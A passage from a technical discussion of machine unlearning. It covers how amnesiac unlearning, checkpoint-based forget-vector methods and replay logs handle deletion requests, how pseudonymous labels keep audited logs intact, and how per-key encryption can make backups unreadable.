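| Federated logs | The client's updates, with traces in other clients' later ones | The rebuilt run's updates, if the server stores them |

A trainer using amnesiac unlearning must therefore either keep the log, which leaves traces of the deleted data in storage, or delete every update from the first affected step on. After that deletion, the examples in the batches that produced those updates can no longer be unlearned this way. Cleaning the later updates instead would mean recomputing them, which is the retraining that the method was meant to avoid.

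Documents to be deleted also contaminate most checkpoints when they are scattered through training. In a single pass through the data with 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, 20 randomly placed documents leave only about 5 checkpoints clean on average. Retraining from a clean checkpoint would replace the contaminated ones, but MSA does not retrain. Suppose one document appeared a fifth of the way through training and another near the end. Deleting the first document properly means discarding the checkpoints from the last four-fifths of training. A later request to delete the second must then start from a checkpoint in the first fifth, and MSA's results on fictitious authors and books were worst with the oldest checkpoints. The trainer could instead try subtracting the forget vector from every later checkpoint, but Rezaei and colleagues did not test this.

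With replay, the log has to keep some information about each deletion, because later replays must leave the slots of all previously deleted examples empty. But if an auditor has registered a hash of the log, erasing an identifier means the log no longer matches that hash. One solution is to give each example a random label before training and keep the link between labels and people in a separate table. After a deletion, the trainer erases that person's row from the table and marks the label as deleted. The original log and its hash stay the same, and the label can no longer be traced to a person.

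Abdullah X's experiments did not cover deletion from backups, caches, the original data source or old checkpoints, or how to retire checkpoints and purge logs over a series of requests. For backups that are hard to edit, the trainer could encrypt each checkpoint or logged update with a separate key. Destroying that key later makes every encrypted copy unreadable, as long as no copy of the key survives in another backup.
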